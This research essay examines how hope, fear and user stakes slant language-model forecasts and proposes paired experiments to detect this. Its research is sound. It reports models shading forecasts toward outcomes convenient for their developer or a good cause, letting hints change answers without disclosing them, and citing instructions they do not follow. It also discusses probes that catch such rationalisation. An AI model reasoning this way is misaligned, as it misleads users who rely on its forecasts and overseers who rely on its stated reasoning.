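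The model may also have been reacting to news that contradicted its earlier estimate. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify when advice contradicted its earlier answer, and 1.1 times as much when advice agreed. Bad news about a patient contradicts a low estimate of risk, so this too would produce a large asymmetry in the lowest-risk group. It would also make good news count for more than bad news in the highest-risk group, but the adjusted score tends to hide such an effect there.

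The results provide little evidence about the leading models. Zeng and Zhang compared good and bad news only in Qwen3-8B, with its written reasoning switched off, and the model forecast poorly. Its Brier score on the real patient records was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50 per cent.

Eight models, all fairly small, were tested on a related problem. When a model saw its own previous estimate along with the patient's current readings, its average error increased by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. In Qwen3-8B, changing only the previous estimate from 10 to 90 per cent raised the new one by 26 points. Its estimates were also 9.5 points higher on average when it could see the previous one. We would expect this rise if bad news raised an estimate by more than later good news lowered it, but it could have other causes.

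### Fear, caution or cost

Fear is the least supported explanation of the hospital results, because the researchers did not induce an emotion or look for one in the model's internal activity.

Medical caution is a more plausible explanation. Doctors and nurses learn to watch for deterioration because it calls for action, and the medical text in a model's training data probably covers warning signs more than signs of recovery. A model that learned from this text might react more to bad readings even if it had no preference about the outcome.

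Some of this caution could be sound, because a patient who improves for a few hours may relapse, which would make improvement weaker evidence than deterioration. Hospital records could settle this, since they show how often patients later needed a ventilator after each kind of change. The model was right if deterioration multiplies the odds of needing a ventilator by nine and improvement divides them by four.

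Unequal costs are a different matter. Failing to notice that a patient needs a ventilator can be fatal, while an unnecessary check costs some time. This is a good reason to act on a small risk, but not to overstate the risk. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, staff should act whenever the probability exceeds

$$\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a missed case}} = \frac{1}{1+9} = 10\%.$$

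A hospital that sets its threshold this way has already allowed for the danger of missing a case. If the model also inflates its probabilities, the hospital counts that danger twice and raises more alarms than it intended.

### Steps in the wrong direction

Comparing a model's responses to good and bad news makes sense only if it responds to evidence fairly consistently. Cho and Koshiyama tested this with sets of four questions in which the evidence for an outcome grew steadily stronger or weaker, so a model's probability estimate should have moved in the same direction at every step. In English, five models moved the wrong way at 28 to 33 per cent of the steps. Across ten languages, the figure for three of those models ranged from 26 to 47 per cent. Random answers would move the wrong way about half the time. The same models did much better on a simpler rule, that two events together can't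 be more likely than one of them alone. In English, they broke it in at most 10 per cent of cases.

The ladders themselves may explain some of the errors. Two of the five models erred on exactly a third of the steps in English, an average of one of the three steps in each of the 24 ladders, and the other three models came close to that. If most ladders had one step where the added evidence was ambiguous, many models would err there. With Zeng and Zhang's numerical readings, by contrast, stronger evidence produced at least as large a revision in more than 97 per cent of cases. Models may follow clear numbers better than verbal hints.

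Inconsistent answers can look like a bias when the sample is small. Suppose a model gives good and bad news equal weight, changing its forecasts by an average of 10 points in response to either, but the individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 20 pieces of good news and 20 of bad, the margin of error on the difference between the two averages is about 12 points, so the model could easily seem to react twice as strongly to one kind of news as to the other.

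Research on people has the same difficulty. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, by Kube, Huhn and Menzel, found that people revised their beliefs slightly more after good climate news than after bad, but the effect did not appear in a second, smaller sample. Zeng and Zhang made thousands of comparisons, so their result is unlikely to be due to chance. But a larger sample would not fix their problem, because it would repeat the mismatch between the good news and the bad.

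## How can motivated reasoning be told apart from sound analysis?

A single forecast can't show motivated reasoning, because someone who wants an outcome and someone with good reason to expect it can give the same number. The best test is to randomly vary what the forecaster wants while keeping everything else the same. This is hard to do with people but easy with a model, which can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers. A model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide, because models often leave out what influenced their answers.

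### The same forecast for different reasons

Suppose three analysts each give a new product a 75 per cent chance of success. Ana has watched many similar launches, and three in four succeeded. Ben and Cara both started at 50 per cent and then read the same market report. Both moved from even odds to 3 to 1, so both treated the report as three times as likely before a success as before a failure. Cara had checked how earlier reports of this kind turned out, whereas Ben owns shares in the company.

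Their forecasts are identical, and Ben and Cara also changed their minds by the same amount. To show that Ben is biased, we would need to know how strong the report really is as evidence. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) makes this point about political beliefs, and Druckman and McGrath (2019) discussed the same problem. Outside the laboratory, we rarely know the true strength of a piece of evidence.

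Experiments don't automatically separate motivated reasoning from sound analysis. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common designs. In one, people read about a study whose methods stay the same while its conclusion either suits their party or doesn't. In the other, the same information comes with an endorsement from their own side or from the other side. Both designs change what people want to believe, but they also change what people have reason to believe. A conclusion that contradicts what a reader already knows gives her a sound reason to suspect the methods, and an endorsement from people she trusts gives her a sound reason to believe the claim.

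Experiments on models can have the same flaw. When Betley and colleagues changed the company a user planned to invest in, they may have changed which facts the model recalled as well as which outcome it favoured.

### Messages with nothing to learn from

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem by giving people messages that should not have changed their minds. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on political topics, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. For each question, they gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the true answer was either higher or lower than their guess. The source of the message was either always right or always wrong, and they had to estimate the chance that it was always right. Accurate answers raised their chance of winning a $10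 bonus.

Let $q$ be a person's probability that the answer is higher than her guess. If the two sources are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{truthful source} \mid \text{“higher”}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}q}{\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)} = q.$$

She has just said that $q$ is one half, so she should answer 50 per cent whether the message is "higher" or "lower". But a Republican who would like to believe that crime rose under Obama may find "higher" more believable.

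People trusted messages that suited their party more than messages that went against it, by 9 percentage points on average. Their trust in messages about neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The gap was larger among strong partisans, and Thaler found it again in a new sample a year later.

The equation also reveals a weakness. If someone's real $q$ is 54.5 per cent in the direction that suits her party, she should rate the welcome message at 54.5 and the unwelcome one at 45.5, a nine-point gap with no bias in how she reads either. This could happen if people guess quickly and then, when the message appears, think again and remember more facts that suit their side. Thaler replies that people spent about as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), but second thoughts could move their beliefs towards their party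 whichever message they read. Thaler accepts that this explanation overlaps with motivated reasoning, since people's politics would still determine which facts came to mind.

Researchers could give a model the same test. They could also check for the weakness by asking the model, just before showing it the message, how likely the answer is to be higher than its guess.

A pleasant outcome does not always give people a motive to distort their reasoning. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) reports experiments with over 1,500 people on topics such as cancer survival, infant mortality and other people's happiness. Participants showed no tendency to favour the good news, and the data rule out an effect even a third as large as the one for politics or self-image. So a model that overrates the chance of good news for strangers may not be copying a human bias.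 A test of wishful thinking should give someone a stake in the outcome, not just use outcomes that most people would call good.

Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024) raise a more basic objection, arguing that wishful thinking can follow Bayes' rule. When people have a goal, evidence can make them feel better or worse than they expected. On this account, they treat this surprise as further information, which tends to support the conclusion they want. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, rechecked the five experiments behind this claim. The results of the first three held up when Borghi and Shankar included participants who had failed attention checks. They found no data or code for the fourth and could reproduce only part of the fifth.

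If Melnikoff and Strohminger are right, a forecaster can follow Bayes' rule correctly and still make an unsound forecast, because one of the inputs, the feeling, can be unrelated to the event. Motivated reasoning can still be detected, though. Suppose a coin toss decides which outcome someone will profit from. The toss gives no evidence about which outcome will happen, so a forecast that changes with the result of the toss is mistaken in at least one of the two cases, however the forecaster arrived at it.

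### Desire or missing information?

Motives are hard to identify without such an experiment. In Manifold markets on people's own goals, prices were 4.4 percentage points too high, and Chen and colleagues compare two explanations. Traders may have wanted the person who set the goal to succeed, or they may have known little about the person and treated the stated goal as evidence of what would happen.

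| Finding | Which explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Prices were 4.4 points too high for personal goals and 0.9 points too high for outside events | Both predict this |
| Prices were only 0.5 points too high when the person would not want the outcome | Unclear |
| On the first day, traders lowered the prices of outside events by 4.5 points and of personal goals by 0.8 | Both predict this |
| Traders who had dealt with the person before picked the winning side no more or less often than strangers | Neither |
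| The person's own trades supplied 38 per cent of the movement towards the right answer, compared with 9 per cent for the creators of markets on outside events | Missing information |

The result for unwanted outcomes, such as a relapse or an illness, is weak evidence that desire influenced traders. Traders who sided with the person should have priced these outcomes too low, and the 294 markets show no clear sign of that. A question about a relapse also doesn't state a plan, so traders with little information had no goal to mistake for evidence. These outcomes happened only 27 per cent of the time and most markets opened at 50 per cent, so both hope for the person and sensible use of base rates would have pushed the price down.

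The result itself is also somewhat uncertain. At the same price, markets on unwanted outcomes were 3.7 points less optimistic than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.149). Chen and colleagues' keyword search found only about half of the unwanted outcomes. When they used human labels to estimate the rest, prices came out 4.2 points too low, as expected if desire biased them, but the uncertainty ranged from 10.8 points too low to 2.3 too high. That estimate depended largely on nine questions.

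The first-day trades show more clearly that traders treated people's goals differently from outside events. In markets where the person never traded, 38 per cent of the goals succeeded and 37 per cent of the outside events happened. Yet on the first day, traders raised the price of the goals by 0.7 points and lowered the price of the outside events by 4.3. Base rates can't explain this difference because they were nearly equal, but either hope or trust in a stated plan could.

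The result for earlier contacts seems to be evidence against desire as the explanation, but people who know someone should also have better information, and these traders did no better than strangers. Perhaps the effects of desire and better information cancelled out, but more likely the measure was too weak, because having "dealt with" someone meant only having traded or commented in another of that person's markets.

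The last row is the best evidence for missing information, because it shows that the person knew, or controlled, something that the other traders had not priced in. But missing information alone doesn't explain why prices were too *high*. Traders who knew nothing about a person but used the base rate would make large errors in both directions, which would average out to about zero. Missing information produces optimism only if traders also give the stated goal too much weight.

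Chen and colleagues conclude that their data can't settle the question. They suggest an experiment that separately varies what observers know about the person and their stake in the person's success. The same ambiguity arises when a model gives a user's thesis plan too high a chance, because the model may be biased in the user's favor or may just have no information beyond the plan. But researchers can run the experiment on a model in an afternoon.

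### A sequence of tests

In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola says political scientists now mostly agree that a test for motivated reasoning has to change the desire itself, but argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. Researchers can't easily make a person want something different without also changing what that person knows. With a model, they can start from the same point each time and change one sentence of the prompt.

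The test begins by assigning the user a stake at random. In half of the runs, the prompt says that the user will make money if a product launch succeeds, and in the other half, if it fails. The same model answers both, so differences in background knowledge can't explain a change in the forecast. The prompt should say that a coin toss decided the stake, because a user who chose to bet on success may know something about the product. It should also ask for the model's own forecast, because a model playing a hopeful investor may be portraying one accurately.

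In each condition, researchers should ask the model for the chance of success and, in a separate request, the chance of failure. This separates the effect of desire from a general tendency to agree. A model that agrees more whenever money is mentioned would give higher estimates for both, while one that favours the user's side would raise one estimate and lower the other.

Each run also has to use the same documents. If the model can search the web, the stake may change what it looks for, as the job offer at Anthropic changed how often Claude cited a particular paper. Using the same documents tests whether the stake changes how the model weighs evidence, and a second version with free searching would test whether it also changes which evidence the model collects.

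Little and Nunnari devised a variation for cases where nobody knows how strong the evidence is. The order in which people receive the same information should not affect their conclusions. But a motive that distorts how people read evidence should have more effect if they have the motive before they read. In one experiment, people learned which party's supporters backed a ballot proposal either before or after reading arguments about it, and the order made no difference. In another, people had to argue for or against a proposal. Those who learned their side after reading the arguments were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the proposal if they had to defend it than if they had to attack it. The difference was nearly 12 per cent for those who knew their side from the start.

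The same test would work on a model, with the stake placed before or after the documents. But a model may give more weight to whatever comes first or last in a prompt, so researchers would also need to measure the effect of moving an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The second result suggests also testing a model that writes a sales pitch for a product and then forecasts how well the product will sell.

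Neutral questions show whether mentioning a stake changes the model's numbers for reasons other than motivated reasoning. For example, the prompt might mention the user's bet on the product launch and then ask about next week's rainfall in another country. If the rainfall forecast also changes, the wording is affecting the model's answers in general. In Yongsatianchot and Marsella's experiment, the word "hopeful" raised estimates even in a practice round where nothing was at stake.

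Researchers can only tell which forecast is right by comparing the forecasts with what happens, so they have to use events whose outcomes will become known. Motivated reasoning can make a forecast more accurate. A model might be too pessimistic when the user has no stake, and the user's hope for success might correct that, just as fear happened to correct a model that had been too slow to call buildings unsafe.

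Finally, researchers should run each question several times, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. They should also report results for each model and each question separately. In Gonzalez-Fernandez's experiment on people, most biases averaged out across the group, although many individuals had large ones. The same could happen across models if some favour the user's side and others overcorrect.

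### A worked example

The first two rows of this table show one model's answers, and the rows below them show a second model's. All the answers are invented.

| Model | Outcome it is told to want | P(success) | P(failure) | Excess over 100 | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Success | 62 | 46 | 8 | 58 |
| First | Failure | 54 | 54 | 8 | 50 |
| Second | Success | 62 | 54 | 16 | 54 |
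| Second | Failure | 54 | 46 | 0 | 54 |

The first model's two answers add up to 108 in both conditions, so its yes-saying is 8 points each time. The correction used earlier on the OptimismBench answers removes it:

$$\text{implied chance of success} = \frac{P(\text{success}) + 100 - P(\text{failure})}{2}.$$

The result is (62 + 100 − 46)/2 = 58 when the model is told to want success and (54 + 100 − 54)/2 = 50 when it is told to want failure. Telling the model to want success instead of failure adds 8 points.

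Asking only about success isn't enough, because both models give identical answers to that question and would show the same 8-point difference (62 − 54). Yet the second model's implied chance of success is 54 in both conditions. The instruction to want success made it more inclined to say yes without changing which outcome it favoured.

We don't know whether the first model's hope for success raised its forecast, its hope for failure lowered it, or both. A third condition in which the model has no stake in the outcome would help separate these effects. If its implied chance of success were 50 per cent in that condition, only the hope for success would have had an effect. If it were 54 per cent, the two hopes would have had equal and opposite effects. We also don't know which forecast is more accurate. If 58 per cent of such launches succeed, the model's forecast was accurate when it was told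 to want success.

An 8-point effect could also be due to chance. If repeated answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, and researchers run each of the four prompts $r$ times, the standard error of the effect is $\sigma/\sqrt{r}$. If $\sigma$ is 10, the margin of error is about plus or minus 20 points with one run of each prompt, and about plus or minus 4 with 25 runs of each. But more runs make the result more certain only for this one product launch, and a general claim about the model would need many different scenarios.

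### How many questions would it take?

Pairing the two conditions on the same question has another advantage, which is that it takes far fewer questions. Without pairing, researchers have to compare forecasts with outcomes, and outcomes involve a lot of luck. If forecasts typically miss by about 0.4, as in the earlier example, the number of resolved questions needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a lean of size $L$ at the usual 5 per cent significance level is about

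$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.4}{L}\right)^2.$$

(The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80 per cent chance.) For a lean of five percentage points, $L$ is 0.05 and $n$ is about 500, which is enough to show that forecasts on one set of questions are too high. Suppose instead that the test is whether desire makes a five-point difference, and the model is told to want success on half of the questions and failure on the other half, which covers different events. Each half would then need about 1,000 resolved questions, because luck affects both averages.

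If the model answers the same question under both conditions, the outcome $o$ drops out:

$$(p_1 - o) - (p_2 - o) = p_1 - p_2.$$

The only variation left is in the model's own answers. If the difference between its two answers has a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, about 70 questions are enough to detect a five-point effect, and the test can be run before any of the events happen. It doesn't replace the larger test, because it measures only how a stake in the prompt changes a forecast. A model whose forecasts don't change with the stake could still be five points too optimistic on every question.

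The unpaired figures are also minimums, because related questions provide less information than independent ones. Five hundred questions about one election, for example, would provide much less than five hundred about unrelated events. The prices in Chen and colleagues' 6,150 markets had a Brier score of 0.105, which would imply a standard error of about 0.4 points for the average gap if the markets were independent. The researchers put it at 0.5, because many markets came from the same people.

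### What written reasoning and internal activity add

Reading a model's explanation of its forecast sometimes reveals bias, as when Claude kept revising its estimate of the number of giraffe spots until the estimate helped a good cause. But a one-sided argument can look balanced, and an explanation may omit what influenced the forecast.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested whether a model's internal activity reveals more about whether its reasoning is motivated. They gave three small open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. The models answered each question once without a hint, then once more for each option, with a hint that this option was correct. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a label in the question's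 formatting that marked the option as correct.

Mirtaheri and Belkin called an answer *motivated* if the model chose the hinted option only when given the hint, *aligned* if it chose that option with or without the hint, and *resistant* if it kept a different answer despite the hint. Motivated and aligned answers look the same to someone who sees only the hinted version, as Ben's and Cara's forecasts do. The models followed hints more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, which fits Kunda's view that motives have more influence when the evidence leaves room for argument.

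The researchers then trained *probes*, small programs that make predictions from a model's internal activity, to tell motivated answers from aligned ones. They left out cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint. For comparison, another model, GPT-5-nano, read the hinted question, the full reasoning and the answer, and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano.

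The early probes could also distinguish motivated answers from all the others, including resistant ones, but not very accurately. Given one motivated case and one other case, both picked at random, they scored the motivated case higher 65 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is accurate enough for choosing which answers to check, but not for rejecting a forecast.

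In one test on Qwen, a probe could also identify which option an expert had recommended. Its accuracy was 99 per cent at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the 25 per cent expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95 per cent near the end. The model may therefore return to the recommendation as it reaches an answer. But the recommended option was easy to identify even when the model did not choose it, so a trace of the recommendation in a model's activity doesn't show that the recommendation determined the answer.

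The early probes may not be detecting a decision to rationalise either. A model is probably easier to sway on questions where it is unsure, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising uncertainty. It could also compare the hinted option with the one the model was already inclined to choose. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't know which features their probes use, or whether those features cause the behaviour. GPT-5-nano is also a small model, and a stronger one might extract more information from the written reasoning.

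Mirtaheri and Belkin use "motivated reasoning" to mean that a hint influences a model's answer and the model doesn't disclose it, whether or not the model or anyone else would prefer the hinted answer. Because a hint is not a desire, this is closer to a student copying an answer and then inventing the working than to a fan expecting her team to win. An expert's opinion is also evidence, so a model that changes its answer because of one may be reasoning well.

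Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to more rationalising. *Bayesian or biased?* found that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking updated their political beliefs to be closer to those of an unbiased reasoner. Researchers could check this in models by running the paired test with short and long reasoning. If the model uses its reasoning to justify the outcome it is told to want, the stake should have a larger effect when the reasoning is longer.

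Probes could be trained on forecasts in the same way, with the hint replaced by a randomly assigned stake. But researchers would still need the paired test to label the training examples by whether the stake had changed the forecast. When the possible motive is known, it is simpler to ask the question again with the stake reversed. A probe would be more useful when nobody knows which outcome a model might favour, if it can detect motives unlike those in its training examples.

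## Can a slanted forecast be corrected?

Users and developers can reduce some slants, but no study has yet shown that a remedy removes an emotional bias from a model's forecasts. Warnings and role prompts have small, unreliable effects. Further training almost eliminated one model's tendency to overreact to recent numbers, but similar training made its stock forecasts too optimistic on average. Subtracting a known error from a forecast works only while the error stays the same.

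### Warning the model

Cho and Koshiyama added a warning to the OptimismBench instructions that AI systems often overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones, and asked GPT-5.4 to correct for this. The model's average estimate fell by 3.6 points, to 46.0. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the warning offset about a third of the model's Skew of +10.

A lower average doesn't show that the model became less biased. A model that followed the warning would lower its estimates for good outcomes and raise them for bad ones, so its average across both kinds of question would hardly change. GPT-5.4's averages without the warning were 54.2 for good outcomes and 55.5 for bad ones. Moving each by five points as instructed would have changed them to 49.2 and 60.5 and left its Skew at +9.7. Lowering every estimate by 3.6 points would have reduced its Skew to +2.5, but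 the model would have favoured good outcomes over bad ones as much as before.

The warning may have been unnecessary for GPT-5.4, which already rated bad outcomes as slightly more likely than good ones. A useful control would be to tell it that AI systems are too *pessimistic*. If its estimates then rose, it would probably be following whatever warning it was given rather than correcting an error it had found.

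A warning about a more specific error did better. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) studied extrapolation, the expectation that recent trends will continue, which ChatGPT had shown in its stock forecasts. They gave the open model Qwen3-32B twelve months of returns for large American companies and asked it to forecast the next month. If one stock had gained 10 percentage points more than another in the latest month, the model's forecast for it was 3.9 points higher, other things being equal. Adding a paragraph that described extrapolation and told the model to avoid it reduced the difference to 2.3 points. The stocks that had gained more tended to do slightly worse the next month, so most of the error remained.

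### Roles and instructions

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of biases. They put 16 questions, mostly classics from psychology, to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. Six questions were about preferences, such as how strongly to avoid losses or how long to wait for a reward. The other ten were about beliefs, and covered errors such as ignoring base rates, expecting tails after a run of heads, and overconfidence. They classified each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) or neither.

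In one preference question, the model has received $1,000 and can either take another $500 or toss a coin for another $1,000. In a second version, it has received $2,000 and can either give up $500 or toss a coin to lose either $1,000 or nothing. Both versions offer the same final amounts, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 attempts.

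These models did much better on beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did so on eight. Across the four model families, the newer large models were about 41 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer a belief question rationally, but about 23 points less likely to do so on a preference question.

This is encouraging, because a forecast is a belief. But textbooks explain many of these puzzles, and the newer models may have learned the answers from them. The questions also didn't test whether hope or fear changes a forecast.

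Bini and colleagues then tried four additions to the prompt. The first two rows of the table compare the results with the original prompt, and the last two with the "rational investor" prompt alone.

| Added text | Questions | Change in rational answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Rational investor" role | Preferences / beliefs | +4.3 / +3.3 |
| "Real-world retail investor" role | Preferences / beliefs | −3.9 / −0.2 |
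| Rational investor, plus a four-step method for choosing | Three questions about risk | About −10, not significant |
| Rational investor, plus a summary of human biases | Three questions about risk | −29 |

The summary of human biases ended by telling the models to avoid them, yet it made their answers much worse. Bini and colleagues blame information overload. The models may also have copied the behaviour they had just read about, as models did in Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments. Copying seems the better explanation, because the four-step method also added a lot of text but had a smaller, uncertain effect.

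The benefit of the "rational investor" role is small and may not carry over to other tasks. When Gao and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that it was a sophisticated rational investor, it extrapolated slightly more, and the difference between forecasts rose from 3.9 to 4.3 points.

A prompt doesn't change the model, so tendencies from training can still interfere with the instruction. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small Llama model to choose safe options, then instructed it to recommend whichever option had the highest potential payoff. In one example, it still chose the safe option, and its stated reasoning was that a guaranteed reward was the highest potential reward. The test was deliberately difficult, but it shows that a model can cite an instruction without following it.

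### Further training

Training can change how a model turns evidence into a forecast. Gao and colleagues first tested this on artificial series of numbers, where they could calculate the best forecast. Each number followed the rule

$$x_t = \rho x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock and $\rho$ is the share of the previous number that carries over. When $\rho$ is 0, past numbers contain no information about the next one, and the best forecast is always zero.

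The model forecast each number twice, first two steps ahead and then one step ahead, so the researchers could see how it revised its forecast after a new number. With $\rho$ at 0, when the model raised a forecast by 10, the actual number was on average about 4.6 below the new forecast. The model had overreacted, as people do in the same task.

The researchers then trained it on about 30,000 examples that paired a series with the best forecast. They used a method called LoRA, which keeps the model's original numbers fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. If $W_0$ is a grid of original numbers and $z$ is its input, the output changes from $W_0z$ to

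$$(W_0 + BA)z,$$

and training adjusts only the much smaller grids $A$ and $B$. The whole procedure cost a few hundred dollars. On new series, the 4.6-point overshoot fell to 0.7, too small to distinguish from zero, and the results for the other five values of $\rho$ were similar.

For stocks, the researchers trained the model on actual returns from 2001 to 2011, used the next four years to decide when to stop training, and tested it on data from 2016 to 2024.

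| | Before training | After training | Actual returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference next month if a stock gained 10 points more this month | +3.9 points | −1.2 points | −0.5 points |
| Average monthly return | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

The model no longer extrapolated on the new data, but it overcorrected, forecasting that recent winners would fall back more than twice as much as they did. Its average forecast had been accurate before training, but afterwards it was 2.9 per cent a month, which was 1.8 points too high. That compounds to about 41 per cent a year, compared with an actual average of 14 per cent. The correction for extrapolation had therefore introduced an optimism bias. Gao and colleagues' main test compares stocks within the same month, so it can't detect an error that raises every forecast equally.

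One possible cause is that the researchers always took the model's most probable answer, which can differ from the average of the returns it had learned from. This wouldn't easily explain a similar problem with the artificial series, where the model was trained on exact forecasts. With $\rho$ at 0, the model's two-step forecasts averaged 3.0 before training and 6.0 after, although the right answer was always zero.

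Training made the stock forecasts more useful for comparing companies. Before training, stocks with higher forecasts performed slightly worse than the others, and afterwards they performed slightly better. Training addresses the cause more directly than a prompt does, but Gao and colleagues tested it only on the kinds of task they had trained for, so a model that stops extrapolating from lists of returns might still extrapolate from news reports.

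Developers could try the same approach on wishful thinking by training a model on questions with known outcomes and randomly varying whether the user wants the event to happen. Because the outcome would be the same either way, training would not reward the model for using the user's wishes.

### What developers aim for

Developers can also try to prevent a slant during post-training. In *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, Nolan (2026) reported in January that Anthropic was moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list of rules. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should point out things people might not want to hear, and giving deliberately vague answers to placate them is a breach of honesty. As part of truth-seeking, Claude should also examine convenient conclusions at least as critically as inconvenient ones. The honesty rules apply to sincere statements, not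 role-play, so Claude could give a hopeful forecast while playing a hopeful fan without breaking them.

A stated aim is not evidence of how a model behaves. In Betley and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 still favoured a conclusion convenient for Anthropic when the user planned to invest in the company. Claude's constitution may still have reduced the slant. To measure its effect, Anthropic would have to compare Claude with an otherwise identical model trained without the constitution.

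### Adjusting the number

Someone who can't retrain a model can still adjust its forecasts. Suppose a model gave 500 past product launches an average 62 per cent chance of success, and 54 per cent succeeded. Its forecasts were 8 points too high on average, so the user subtracts 8 points from each new one, and 70 per cent becomes 62. Near 0 or 100 per cent, it is better to adjust the odds, because subtraction can produce impossible probabilities. Adjusting forecasts doesn't remove the cause of the error, and it assumes that new forecasts will have the same error.

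A correction that works for one wording of a question can fail for another. Suppose a launch has a 54 per cent chance of success, but a model asked whether it will succeed gives 62 per cent. If the error came from optimism, the same model asked whether the launch will fail might give 38 per cent, and adding 8 points would correct this to 46. But if the error came from a tendency to favour yes answers, the model would give failure 54 per cent, and adding 8 points would double the error from 8 points to 16.

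A correction for one model may not suit another, or even a later version of the same model. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), five models answered 300 questions from a prediction market with 64 to 69 per cent accuracy. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for a version of GPT-5.2.

Removing a lean may not help much, even when the lean is fairly stable. Chen and colleagues used Manifold markets from before 2025 to learn a correction for the overpricing of personal goals, then applied it to 1,297 later markets. The Brier score improved by 1.5 per cent, from 0.141 to 0.139, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A large improvement was unlikely because the average lean across all the personal goals, 4.4 points, adds only about 0.002 to the Brier score.

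Most of the remaining error came from the market's failure to distinguish goals that would succeed from goals that would fail. If two goals are both priced at 55 per cent and only one will succeed, lowering both prices to 50 doesn't show which one. Telling them apart takes more information. When missing facts cause a slant, supplying them can address the cause, as Chinese news did for ChatGPT's forecasts of Chinese share prices and stated base rates did in OptimismBench.

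Forecasters can also combine the model's forecast with someone else's. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports that combining models' forecasts with market prices improved predictions of which words companies would use on calls with investors. Unlike a fixed subtraction, a market price can add information about each question. But it can also add the market's own bias, such as Polymarket's overestimates of Russian captures in Ukraine.

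### Correcting too much

If a forecaster has a lean of $b$, subtracting $k$ from its forecasts leaves a lean of $b-k$. When $b$ is positive, this makes the lean smaller only if $k$ is less than $2b$. If a user subtracts 10 points, a model that was 5 points too optimistic becomes 5 points too pessimistic, and a model that had no lean becomes 10 points too pessimistic.

The size of a correction is harder to control with instructions, because nobody knows in advance how many points a warning will take off a forecast. For example, Ho and colleagues' stricter instruction made GPT-5.4 reject even the sound research proposals.

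Needless pessimism can go unnoticed. When someone decides against opening a shop because of a pessimistic forecast, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, whereas the failure of a shop opened because of an optimistic forecast reveals the error. A developer who learns only from the shops that opened will mostly see forecasts that were too optimistic, and may keep making the model more pessimistic. To avoid this, developers can test corrections on events that don't depend on the model's advice, such as elections or the results of companies that never saw the forecast, and measure the bias separately for good and bad outcomes.
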